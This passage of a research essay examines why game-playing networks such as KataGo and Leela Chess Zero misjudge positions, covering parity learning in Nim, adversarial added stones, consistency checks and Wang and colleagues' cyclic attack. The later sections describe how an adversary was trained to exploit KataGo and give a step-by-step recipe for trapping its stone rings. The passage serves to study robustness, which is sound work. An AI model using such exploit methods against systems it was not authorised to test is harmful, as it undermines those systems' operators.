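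The programs still got better at beating their own earlier versions, although the seven-heap program stopped improving after about 420 rounds. Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which wins from the usual starting position, from an "expert", which plays correctly from every position. A champion can steer the game towards positions it knows. KataGo's record is similar, since its opponents rarely create positions where a large ring of stones is in danger.

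Two control experiments tested whether self-play caused the network's low accuracy. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored a separate policy and value for every five-heap position. The table's policy reached about 80% accuracy, twice the network's. A table can't generalise to positions absent from its training data, so self-play must have covered most positions and produced mostly usable training targets.

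That argument is weaker for seven heaps, where they did not try a table. If the 500 rounds used 50,000 games of about 16 moves, the average length of a random game, the network encountered at most 800,000 positions, counting repeats. Seven-heap Nim has 645,120 different positions, and self-play keeps repeating the same openings, so positions the network never encountered could explain part of the failure.

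The other control kept the board and its encoding but let each player take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, to avoid running out of moves first. The network learnt this within ten rounds. It could evidently read the board, but "take one" is such an easy rule that the result does little to explain why parity is hard.

### Representing parity and learning it

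A recurrent network can represent parity with a single bit of memory, which it flips whenever it reads a 1. Transformers can represent parity too, but training has trouble finding the weights. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this through sensitivity. For each input, they count the bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, then average this count over all inputs of length n. The average is n for parity, because flipping any bit changes the answer. It grows only like √n for majority, which outputs 1 when more than half the bits are 1s, and it is 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

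A transformer that computes a highly sensitive function is provably brittle. Suppose its output is +1 or −1 and all its weights shift very slightly in a random direction. On long enough inputs, the average squared change in the output is at least the function's sensitivity divided by the input length n, less a small term that shrinks as the network gets wider. For parity this ratio is 1, so even a tiny shift changes the output substantially. For majority and the first bit, the ratio approaches zero as n grows. The correct weights for parity therefore lie in a very narrow minimum of the loss, surrounded by much worse weights, and gradient descent is unlikely to find it.

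In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, Hahn and Rofin found that the minimum in the loss for parity got steeper as the inputs got longer, while the other functions showed little change. Some transformers learned parity on 25 bits, and their error dropped suddenly to zero just as the steepness jumped. Parity on inputs of this size is therefore hard to learn, but possible.

Another of their experiments is closer to the situation of a Go program with gaps in its training games. They generated random yes-or-no functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The transformers filled in the missing inputs with a smoother rule than the true one. Over all 1,024 inputs, the functions they learned were less sensitive than the true functions, and training on fewer examples lowered the sensitivity further.

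None of this directly explains the Nim result, because the theorem is about transformers and Zhou and Riis used an LSTM. Hahn and Rofin cite experiments in which recurrent networks learnt parity easily and applied it correctly to longer inputs, so it is too strong to say that neural networks in general can't learn parity. Playing Nim takes more than parity, since the network must also convert heaps to binary and choose a move. Self-play also supplies worse labels, because it marks all of the winner's positions as won, including those that a perfect opponent would have won. According to Zhou and Riis, even a modest share of wrong labels could reduce a network to guessing on parity in their earlier experiments.

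### Encoding, labels and extra steps

A row of 1s for each heap is an awkward encoding for a rule about binary digits. Riis therefore trained a different network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on positions with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, encoded in binary. Training used a million examples, each listing every winning move, instead of self-play. The network chose a winning move in only about 8% of test positions, and 200 passes through the training data made almost no difference.

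A second version also received the previous board, which always had a nim-sum of zero. This makes the task much easier, because if the opponent has just reduced a heap from 5 to 4, the nim-sum must now be 101 XOR 100 = 001, whatever the other heaps contain. The two-board version was right 54% of the time after 23 passes and 99.998% after 178. Nearly all its mistakes after 23 passes were in the lowest binary digit alone, so it had learnt the rule for the other three digits first.

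The one-board version failed even with binary input and perfect labels, so neither the encoding nor self-play can fully explain the failure. A lack of units is not an obvious explanation either, because 20 hidden units are in principle enough to compute the parity of 20 bits. But Riis trained each version only once, and did not show that a network this small can also use the parities to choose a move.

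Riis proves a representation limit for idealised networks with a fixed number of layers and with weights and thresholds from a fixed, bounded range. No such network of reasonable size can compute parity on inputs of every length. Like the theorems about graph connectivity, this one concerns inputs of unlimited size, and Riis notes that the networks in the experiments don't meet its conditions.

Better labels made a large difference in Chomp, a related game played on a rectangular grid. Each move removes a square and everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top left corner loses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared convolutional networks trained by ordinary self-play with ones that also learnt from a perfect solver's moves, keeping the architecture and the amount of search the same.

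The share of moves in full games that matched the solver's rose from 47% to 100% on a 10×11 board and from 61% to 95% on a 9×10 board. Showing the network three recent boards instead of one, an idea borrowed from the work on Nim, did not help, probably because a bite changes too much of a Chomp position at once. The network could evidently represent the right moves in these games but had not learnt them from ordinary self-play. Even the solver-taught version had not learnt a fully general rule, since it was right in only 83% of 35 positions from random play on the 10×11 board.

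Kong and colleagues also counted how often players won from theoretically lost positions in self-play. In Connect Four, this happened 14% of the time, because the opponent missed the winning line. Training on such results could keep a Go program's evaluation of rings wrong. In ordinary Chomp training, however, players won from lost positions only 3 to 4% of the time, so wrong results are unlikely to be the main problem there. The solver's labels also identify the winning move, which the result of a game does not.

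Extra computation helps if it breaks the problem into small steps. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step only combines the previous answer with one new bit, and the steep pit in the loss landscape disappeared even for inputs of about 300 bits.

Riis found a way to get such steps from playing out the game. If both sides take one counter at a time, the first player wins exactly when the total number of counters is odd, which gives the lowest digit of the nim-sum. Three similar rules give the other digits. Networks trained to imitate all four rules correctly classified 2,000 test positions as won or lost, compared with 77% for the first rule alone. But Riis designed these rules from the known solution. Ordinary search doesn't have that solution to guide it, which is why it could make millions of visits and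 barely explore the winning move.

### How far Nim resembles Go

Zhou and Riis note that part of a Go board usually gives some indication of who is ahead, while part of a Nim board can give none. Go is also less sensitive than parity in most positions, since moving one stone in a settled area doesn't change the result. A capturing race is closer to majority than to parity, because it compares two counts. Majority is easy for transformers on average, but when the counts are almost equal, as in a close race, a single bit can change the answer.

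Reachability, a form of the graph connectivity problem, links parity to Go more directly. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that the sensitivity of reachability can grow in proportion to input length, as it does for parity. Applying Go's capture rule involves a problem of this kind, but on a small board where most groups are short and compact. Nobody has shown that positions in real Go games are anywhere near as sensitive.

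An example from chess suggests that small parity problems do little harm in ordinary play. Zhou and Riis composed an endgame that works like Nim with heaps of 3 and 2. The policy of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program, gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But its value network evaluated the winning move correctly, and the program switched to that move after searching only a few positions.

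Of the three explanations, a learning bias best fits the results from Nim and related games. Riis's one-board network had 800,000 correct training examples and still didn't learn the rule, and solver labels improved the Chomp network unevenly, as expected from a learning bias. Coverage also matters, at least with seven heaps. These results make it plausible that a strong Go program has learnt a convenient rule that fails on rings. However, they come from small networks, and a partly correct rule is far more useful in most Go positions than in Nim.

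## Equivalent positions judged differently, 2022 to 2023

Researchers can find mistakes in a strong Go or chess program, even without a formula like the nim-sum, by comparing its evaluations of two positions that must have the same value. If it gives one a 90% chance of winning and the other 20%, at least one evaluation is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Two positions can be equivalent by exact symmetry. The rules of Go don't depend on direction, so rotating or reflecting the board produces an equivalent position. Four rotations, each with or without a reflection, give eight versions of every position. A programmer can generate them without knowing how to play, and can build the symmetry into a network. In chess, all eight versions are equivalent only if the position has no pawns or castling rights, because pawns move in one direction and castling depends on where the king and rook started.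 Every chess position does have an equivalent in which White and Black trade places.

Two positions can also be equivalent because they have the same winner and the same best move. For example, a stone added deep inside an opponent's secure territory is usually wasted, so it changes neither. A few points away, the same stone might save a group. Unlike recognizing a rotated board, telling these two cases apart requires understanding the game.

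### Meaningless stones in Go

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for positions where adding one or two meaningless stones makes a strong Go program blunder. In one example, Black can kill several white stones by playing at E1, on the bottom edge, and KataGo finds the move. After the team adds one stone in each of two settled areas, KataGo with 50 visits plays at E11 instead. That move saves four black stones but gives up much more territory. Even amateurs can see E1 is still the right move.

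The team used a stronger program, KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits, to decide which stones were meaningless. A stone qualified if it changed KataGo's estimate of the winning chances by at most 10 percentage points, with the same player to move, and lay in an area that almost certainly belonged to one side. When the team added two stones, one black and one white, each had to qualify on its own. Because the added stones might cause KataGo to make errors too, the team made its search include the move that was best before the change.

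The team ran two kinds of attack. A value attack succeeds if the program evaluates the original position about right but is off by at least 50 points after the change. A policy attack succeeds if the program's move in the original position is sound but its move after the change loses at least 50 points. The original move must still be good in the changed position, so that a human can compare the two moves.

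A game had about 600,000 changed positions on average, too many to examine with 800 visits each. The team therefore worked backwards from the end of the game. If adding a stone at a given point made a difference late in the game, it would probably have made a difference one move earlier too, so they could usually skip that point in earlier positions. They also ran the target program first and used the examiner only if the target's output had changed enough for the attack to be possible, which ruled out more than 99% of the candidates. The method was usually over 100 times faster than checking every position.

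The team tested the networks of four programs, without search, on 99 games played by AlphaGo versions and professionals. The table shows the share of games in which the team found at least one successful attack.

| Program | Value, one stone | Value, up to two stones | Policy, one stone | Policy, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% | 100% | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 92% | 97% |
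| ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 87% | 96% |

These percentages make the programs look more fragile than they are, because an attack counts as successful if it finds a single bad position anywhere in a game. The policy attack on KataGo tried about 128,000 positions per game on average. One-sided games were much harder to attack. In 20 games between KataGo's 40-block network and a far weaker version of KataGo, no single stone led the policy to lose 70 points or more.

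Search helped, but not at first. The next table shows the results for KataGo on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

| Visits | Value, one stone | Value, up to two stones | Policy, one stone | Policy, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

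At 50 visits, one stone was enough to cause a losing move in four of the 19 games, and one or two stones were enough in 13. In the E1 example, the network gave the winning move such a low policy probability that 50 visits did not reveal its value. KataGo needs about 128 visits for superhuman play, so these figures do not show how often the attack would work at that level.

Three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, then checked 100 random examples. They quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90 of them, and agreed about the other ten after longer thought. They could identify every blunder by a network without search, but only 70% of the blunders by programs with search, which tended to be subtler.

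Many of the policy errors came from relying too much on the last move. Go networks typically receive the recent moves as well as the current board, and the added stones appear as the most recent moves. In the E1 example, the network found the right move without search when its input instead showed a white stone at E3 as the last move. Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's policy over the real order of moves and a changed order with a different last move. This cut the success rate of the policy attack from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two.

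Reordering the moves leaves the same stones on the board, so misreading the board can't be the whole problem. In self-play, the last move is usually a good clue to where to play next. A network that relies on it will do well in training but fail when the last move is pointless. This reliance would be a learning bias that the training games rarely correct.

The team found similar errors in NoGo, a Go variant in which players may not capture. In 10 of 20 self-play games, they could make a strong network choose a losing move that a much weaker program recognised as a mistake. The weaker program had lost all 1,000 of its games against the network.

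### Contradictions in chess

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in Leela Chess Zero. They gave it 400 visits per position, enough for superhuman play. It rated each position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. The team ran four checks:

- Board symmetry: a position without pawns or castling rights should keep its value when the board is rotated or reflected. The team generated random positions with four pieces on each side, applied seven random transformations to each, and recorded the largest difference.
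- Colour swap: a position should keep its value when White and Black trade places.
- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change who is winning.
- Recommended move: playing the program's own preferred move should hardly change the evaluation, which already assumes the best play.

The last three checks used middlegame positions from master-level games.

| Check | Positions | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
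|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 equals the gap between an even position and one where a player can expect to score 75%. The difference was larger than this for about 180 of the random boards and 120 of the recommended moves. Rotating or mirroring a position changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White a mating attack. After that move, the estimate fell to 0%.

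The rows are not directly comparable because the symmetry check takes the largest of several differences and uses positions unlike those in most games. The rate for colour swaps is probably low because AlphaZero-style chess programs turn the board so that the player to move is always at the bottom. The network then receives almost the same input for both positions, so its evaluations are unlikely to differ much.

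More search greatly reduced the contradictions at first. With a single visit, playing the recommended move changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 3.2% of positions, about 100 times the rate at 400 visits. An eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 visits reduced the contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues also searched for contradictions with a genetic algorithm. It kept the positions with the largest contradictions, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated. At 1,600 visits, between 0.2% and 0.5% of the positions it tried had a difference above 0.5, compared with 0.05% of a random sample. A low average rate therefore gives little protection against an opponent looking for mistakes.

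The team ran the same checks on two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman chess program. One used a small neural network to evaluate positions, and the other used rules written by human experts. Both gave contradictory evaluations on all four checks. With about 81,000 positions per search, evaluations differed by more than 0.25 on 3.6% of the symmetric boards for the version with a network and 12.4% for the version without one. The rate for the version without a network fell to 1.2% when it searched about 4.1 million positions, the number it needed to match Leela's strength. Such contradictions can evidently arise without convolution or any neural network.

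### Repeating the tests on newer programs

*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) re-examined similar contradictions that Méndez and colleagues had reported in Stockfish 15. In the original tests, the engine searched only ten half-moves ahead, and many positions were random or came from puzzles. Martin's team reproduced the results under the same conditions, then tried Stockfish 16, deeper searches and 21,000 positions from real games.

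The program was much more consistent on real positions at a depth of 20 half-moves. Almost no contradictions between mirrored boards remained once the team ignored differences below 0.3 of a pawn. Deeper search did not generally reduce contradictions on the original set of positions. But in a sample of 200 realistic positions, the contradictions always disappeared beyond some depth, which varied by position.

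Most of the contradictions at a depth of ten came from the order in which Stockfish searches moves. Its fixed rule for listing legal moves produces a different order when the board is mirrored. The search then follows different lines first, which affects which other lines it skips. Martin and colleagues modified the program to use matching orders on both boards. At a depth of ten, this removed over 95% of the differences on random positions and about two thirds on real ones. At a depth of 20, it removed only 5 to 10% completely, though about half became negligible. They consider the effect of move order a harmless feature of the search.

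That explanation doesn't apply to Leela, which uses a different kind of search. Leela's evaluations were most inconsistent when it used its network with almost no search, so the network is probably the main source of the inconsistency.

Large language models do much worse on such tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 pairs of pawnless chess positions that differed by a half turn of the board. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often declared legal positions illegal, and in 818 answers they wrongly gave an extra king as the reason. They received each board as a line of text, so many of these errors are probably misreadings of the notation. Because language models are transformers, the results show that attention does not guarantee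 symmetry, but they are weak evidence about a transformer trained to play a board game.

### What symmetry can repair

One remedy is to train the network on positions in random orientations. It then sees a pattern facing left as often as facing right, and should learn to treat the two alike. But it may not, especially if the pattern is rare in every orientation. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports a similar limit for image-recognition networks. Increasing their size and improving their training made them about as symmetric as special design features did, but they were less symmetric on images unlike those in the training set.

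A second remedy is to run the network on all eight versions of a position and average the results. If v is the network's value and d₁ to d₈ are the eight rotations and reflections, the averaged value of a position s is

v̄(s) = (v(d₁(s)) + v(d₂(s)) + … + v(d₈(s))) ÷ 8

Rotating s only changes the order of the eight terms, so the average is exactly the same for every version. For the policy, the program turns each set of move probabilities back to the original orientation before averaging them. Evaluating all eight versions takes eight times as much computation as evaluating one. AlphaGo used less computation by choosing one random orientation for each position in its search, and the differences averaged out over many positions.

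Averaging over all eight orientations gives equivalent positions the same evaluation, but that evaluation can still be wrong. If the network gives a lost position a 20% chance of winning in two orientations and 90% in the other six, the average is 72.5%.

The third remedy is an equivariant network, which is symmetric by construction. Such a network typically applies each filter in every orientation, with shared weights, so rotating the board rotates the output of every layer. A filter can still detect a lopsided pattern, because the same layer contains its rotated copies. *Equivariant MuZero* (2023) uses equivariant networks in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game. The paper proves that if all the networks in the program are symmetric under the four rotations, so are the moves the program selects.

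It is less clear whether this is worth the trouble for a large network. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared transformers with and without built-in symmetry on a physics problem about interacting rigid bodies. The ordinary transformers needed more examples, but training on transformed copies made up for this, given enough passes through the data. The symmetric ones still performed better at every computing budget the team tested.

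Averaging a Go network's outputs over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, or using an equivariant architecture, would remove contradictions between those orientations. Training on randomly oriented boards would reduce the contradictions. A search that considers moves in a fixed order could still reintroduce small differences. In chess, all eight symmetries apply only in the rare positions with no pawns or castling rights.

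None of the three remedies directly addresses meaningless stones, forced moves or recommended moves, because the positions in those pairs are not rotations or reflections of each other. The remedies wouldn't fix a misjudged ring of stones either, because a perfectly symmetric network that evaluates a doomed ring as safe will make the same mistake in all eight orientations. Lan and colleagues suggest training on the many bad positions their search can find, but did not test this.

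### Architecture or training

Neither Lan's team nor Fluri's compared different architectures trained on the same games. The four Go programs all use convolution but differ in size and training. KataGo, by far the strongest, was also the hardest to trick into a bad move, but Leela Zero's value network was harder to mislead than KataGo's. The version of Leela Chess Zero that Fluri's team tested was probably convolutional too, since the project lists 15 residual blocks with 512 filters for the training run that apparently produced it. The project has since moved to transformers, as its *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes.

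A limit on what the networks can represent is still an unlikely explanation for most of these errors. If a network evaluates a board correctly in one orientation, it has enough layers for the task, and the same network with rotated weights would evaluate the rotated board correctly. In the E1 example, KataGo's network found the winning move with the same board and weights once its input showed a different last move.

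These errors more likely come from training than from architecture. The reliance on the last move suggests a learning bias, and self-play contains few pointless moves that would correct it. Random pawnless chess positions are also rare in ordinary games, so gaps in the training data may contribute to the symmetry errors. But a transformer trained on the same games might have learnt different shortcuts, so the architecture could still affect which mistakes appear.

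These errors are also harder to exploit than errors an opponent can provoke during play. Lan's team could add stones to a recorded game, but had no systematic way to steer a program into the resulting positions. With the cyclic attack, an opponent steers the program from the first move toward a position it misjudges.

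## The cyclic attack and the theory that convolution causes it, 2022 to 2023

Wang and colleagues trained a second Go program, which they call the adversary, to beat KataGo by any legal means. They did not look by hand for positions that KataGo misjudges, and learnt about the weakness on rings only from the adversary's games.

### Training the adversary

A self-play program learns from both sides of its games, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learnt only from its own turns, because it was meant to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The team could run KataGo's network on any position, but did not use its weights. The adversary's network started from random weights and was small, with 6 blocks and 96 channels compared with KataGo's 40 and 256, so each evaluation took about a forty-eighth as much computation.

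The adversary also searched differently from a normal program, which models its opponent as choosing moves the way it does itself. The adversary's search used KataGo's own policy to predict KataGo's moves. This works well when KataGo plays without search, but less well when KataGo's search picks a different move from the one its policy favors. A more accurate version ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, but this took too much computation for most experiments.

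An untrained network loses almost every game against a superhuman one, so the team trained the adversary on a curriculum of 28 stages. The first opponent was an early 6-block version of KataGo without search. Later stages used stronger networks, up to the strongest one with a reliable rating, and then raised that network's search from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary moved up a stage whenever its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50% and later 75%.

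The first training run produced a different attack, called the pass attack. The adversary secured one corner, left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules, the scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring the area around them, so the adversary won. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the adversary used 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo.

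The team patched KataGo with a rule against passing while it still had moves outside its own secure territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The team then repeated the training against this version, which produced the cyclic attack.

Training the second adversary took about 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the 15,881 or more used to train KataGo. A version from about halfway through training, which had used 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but the later ones took a lot of computation because KataGo searched so much in them.

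The table shows how the finished adversary did, always with 600 visits per move of its own.

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

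The last two rates have a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

More search does help in individual positions. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each that KataGo could still have won. KataGo found a winning move in five of the ten with 50,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000. But that version of the adversary had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The finished adversary set deeper traps, and in five positions from its wins against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

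### How a game unfolds

In one game the team analysed in detail, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened so poorly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning rose above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board, a group any experienced player would consider dead. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

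From move 74, the adversary used its dead stones to start an encirclement. KataGo's stones around them linked up into a ring with no connection to the rest of its position, and the adversary slowly closed in on the ring from outside over more than a hundred moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and still won by a huge margin. According to the team's expert, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere and could not recover in the remaining 109 moves.

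KataGo typically puts its winning chances above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary gives up most of the board and relies on one enormous capture, so the final scores are lopsided whether it wins or loses. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows sample wins against KataGo with 10 million visits by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and two sample losses by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

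KataGo's wins are not good evidence that it noticed the danger. The team examined ten of them, and in each the adversary had built its trap, either a full ring or one with a single stone missing. In four games the adversary had a chance to capture the ring but played elsewhere. In the other six, KataGo broke out or connected the ring to another group, but those moves also made sense as ordinary tidying up by a player far ahead.

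People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. *Human games*, a page of the team's game records, lists 14 wins in 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo version that was then the strongest program available on the KGS server. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring but lost on points. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone.

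The 2023 LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* turns the method into a recipe:

1. Build a small group inside the program's territory, with barely enough room to live.
2. Let the program surround it, and loosely surround the surrounding stones in turn.
3. Start filling the ring's liberties, even if an honest count suggests that the race is lost.
4. Keep going while the program plays small, unhurried moves elsewhere.

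Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had set up the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210. The meaningless stones that Lan and colleagues added to recorded games worked only at particular points in particular positions, but the cyclic attack does not need an exact arrangement of stones. Whatever causes the mistake must therefore apply to rings of many shapes.

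### The same mistake in other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted these opponents' moves.

These rates are low but still surprising for such a weak player. The adversary lost two games to a novice on the team, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, the team worked out that someone who scored 3.5% against the top-ranked human would be among the best 250 players in the world.

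The win rates probably understate how badly the other programs judge rings. Pelrine, who could adapt his play, beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against it when it used 4,096. Wu entered test positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another open-source copy of AlphaZero. All three misjudged the rings about as badly as KataGo did. Wu thought the win rates were low mainly because the adversary had trained only against KataGo, though the other programs might also happen to prefer moves that interfere with the attack.

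Reports about other programs soon followed. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) mentions players who had beaten Sai and Fine Art in the same way. According to the team's website, Golaxy and Fine Art had also misjudged ring positions in a video by a Chinese player.

*Adversarial policies in Go* points out that all these programs use convolution. But the open-source ones also copy AlphaZero's training method, and their self-play games probably contain as few endangered rings as KataGo's. The shared weakness rules out a bug in KataGo's code or an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the architecture or the training games.

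### Wu's theory of the running total

An appendix to the paper by Wang and colleagues gives a short version of Wu's explanation, and Wu explained it at length under the LessWrong post. Wu's explanation is that KataGo counts liberties by keeping a running total. A convolutional network can do this by reserving some channels to pass totals from stone to neighbouring stone in each direction.

Suppose a stone receives a count of three liberties for the stones to its east, and has one liberty of its own to the north. It then passes a count of four to its western neighbour. A separate count carries liberties from west to east in the same way. In a group shaped like a chain or a tree, counts that arrive from different directions come from different stones, so the network can add them without counting any stone's liberties twice.

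In a ring of stones, the totals never reach an end. The numbers in this example are invented, not measured from KataGo. A ring of 24 stones, such as the outline of a square seven points wide, has six liberties, one beside every fourth stone. The network has 40 layers, and each layer moves the totals along by one stone.

- Clockwise, a total passes 40 stones in 40 layers. That is one and two thirds laps of the ring, so it collects about 6 × 40 ÷ 24 = 10 liberties.
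- Anticlockwise, another total collects about 10 more.
- Together they give about 20 liberties, when the ring has 6.

If the same 24 stones form an open chain with the same six liberties, both totals stop growing when the count reaches the ends of the chain. For any stone, the liberties counted on its two sides plus its own add up to 6, and more layers don't change that sum.

An error of this size easily reverses a capturing race. If the enemy group in the race has ten liberties, a ring with six loses even when its owner moves first. A ring with 20 would win comfortably, so a network that reads six liberties as 20 has no reason to defend the ring.

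The network in the illustration would count correctly if it stopped after about 12 layers, when the two totals have met on the far side of the ring. But a long chain needs more layers, so stopping then would give the wrong count for it. To handle both, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which Wu expected to take up more of its capacity and be harder to learn.

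Learning to do so would also bring very little reward in training, because large weak rings are rare. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually news in the Go world.

Wu's explanation combines a learning bias with a gap in the training data. Wu thought the network could represent the correct method but training failed to find it, so this is not a representation limit. Wu summed up the explanation as convolutional networks plus scarce data, and was just over 70% confident that it was right in outline, even if the details were wrong. Wu thought that whether a transformer would do better "could go either way".

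In this illustration, the overcount should shrink as rings get longer and grow as networks get deeper. In 40 layers, each total makes exactly one lap of a 40-stone ring, so the network's liberty count would be twice the true number. In an 80-stone ring, each total covers half the ring and the sum is correct. Comparing rings of different lengths would make a good test, but Wang and colleagues did not vary ring length in this way. A real network need not pass totals along in every layer, so its errors could follow a less regular pattern.

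The adversary trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, but it builds rings and wins only on those of at least 12×12. This offers a little support for Wu's claim that small rings are harmless, but smaller boards could also lack the room for a ring, an enclosed group and an encirclement.

### Testing the theory

The LessWrong post's author doubted that liberty counting could fully explain the error, since KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied with edited positions. In the first, a ring surrounds an enemy group, and KataGo misjudged the position. In two others, the enemy group is just as firmly shut in, but a crosscut breaks the ring. In a crosscut, two black stones sit on diagonally opposite corners of a small square and two white stones sit on the other corners, so neither pair can connect there. KataGo evaluated both positions correctly.

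Positions like these repeatedly gave the same result, whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or inside. The closed ring therefore triggers the error, rather than the enclosed group or the inner liberties.

However, the network could have learnt that closed rings are safe, without counting anything, because in ordinary games a large closed ring usually surrounds enough of its owner's territory for two eyes. This shortcut would also fail on the first position and succeed on the other two, so the edits do not show what the network computes. It would still be a learning bias, but it would have much less to do with passing messages between neighbours, and a transformer might learn it just as easily.

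KataGo's inputs mark groups with one, two or three liberties, which is another problem for a theory based on counting alone. A ring one or two moves from capture normally has at most three liberties, so the network is given the correct number, yet its estimated chance of winning often stays above 99%. Either the network's running total outweighs this input, or the estimate depends on something besides the number of liberties.

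An earlier version of the adversary, trained for about 220 million steps, consistently beat KataGo playing without search. It won by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. KataGo's final mistake was often to fill one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected. KataGo's inputs also mark those two liberties.

This early attack won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, because KataGo could usually still save the group until just before the capture, and a modest search is enough to detect a capture that close. The adversary did not learn to build rings that were beyond saving several moves earlier until it approached 500 million steps. KataGo's network evidently has trouble with large groups in general, and when the group is a closed ring, this leads to a mistake that search can't easily correct.

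Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They ran KataGo's network on three of their pairs of nearly identical boards, where one board in each pair had a closed ring and the other didn't. They then compared the two boards' activations, which are the numbers that each channel holds for each point of the board.

In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board, and earlier layers had no comparable difference. The same channels stood out when the team gave one ring position to two versions of KataGo, from before and after Wu added ring positions to its training. As a control, the team moved a stone on a board where the ring was already broken, and these channels did not react unusually.

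Running totals should instead appear as activations on the stones of the ring that grow from layer to layer. A channel that changes everywhere, even far from the ring, is more likely to hold a summary, perhaps of who is winning. In two of the three pairs, KataGo's estimate of the winner changes sharply when the ring breaks, so a channel for the winner would change too. The sign of the activations also depended on whose turn it was, as it might for such a summary. In the third pair, where the ring was safe anyway, the same channels differed less.

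The team warns that layer 26 may only reflect an error that arises earlier. The version trained on ring positions begins to differ noticeably from the older one at around layer 16, and differs clearly at layers 21 and 22.

An experiment with the architecture was also inconclusive. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, the team reported that training convolutional networks with windows larger than the usual 3×3 did not improve the problem with rings. Larger windows let each layer reach further, so information needs fewer steps to get around a ring, and this should have helped if slow relaying were the whole problem.

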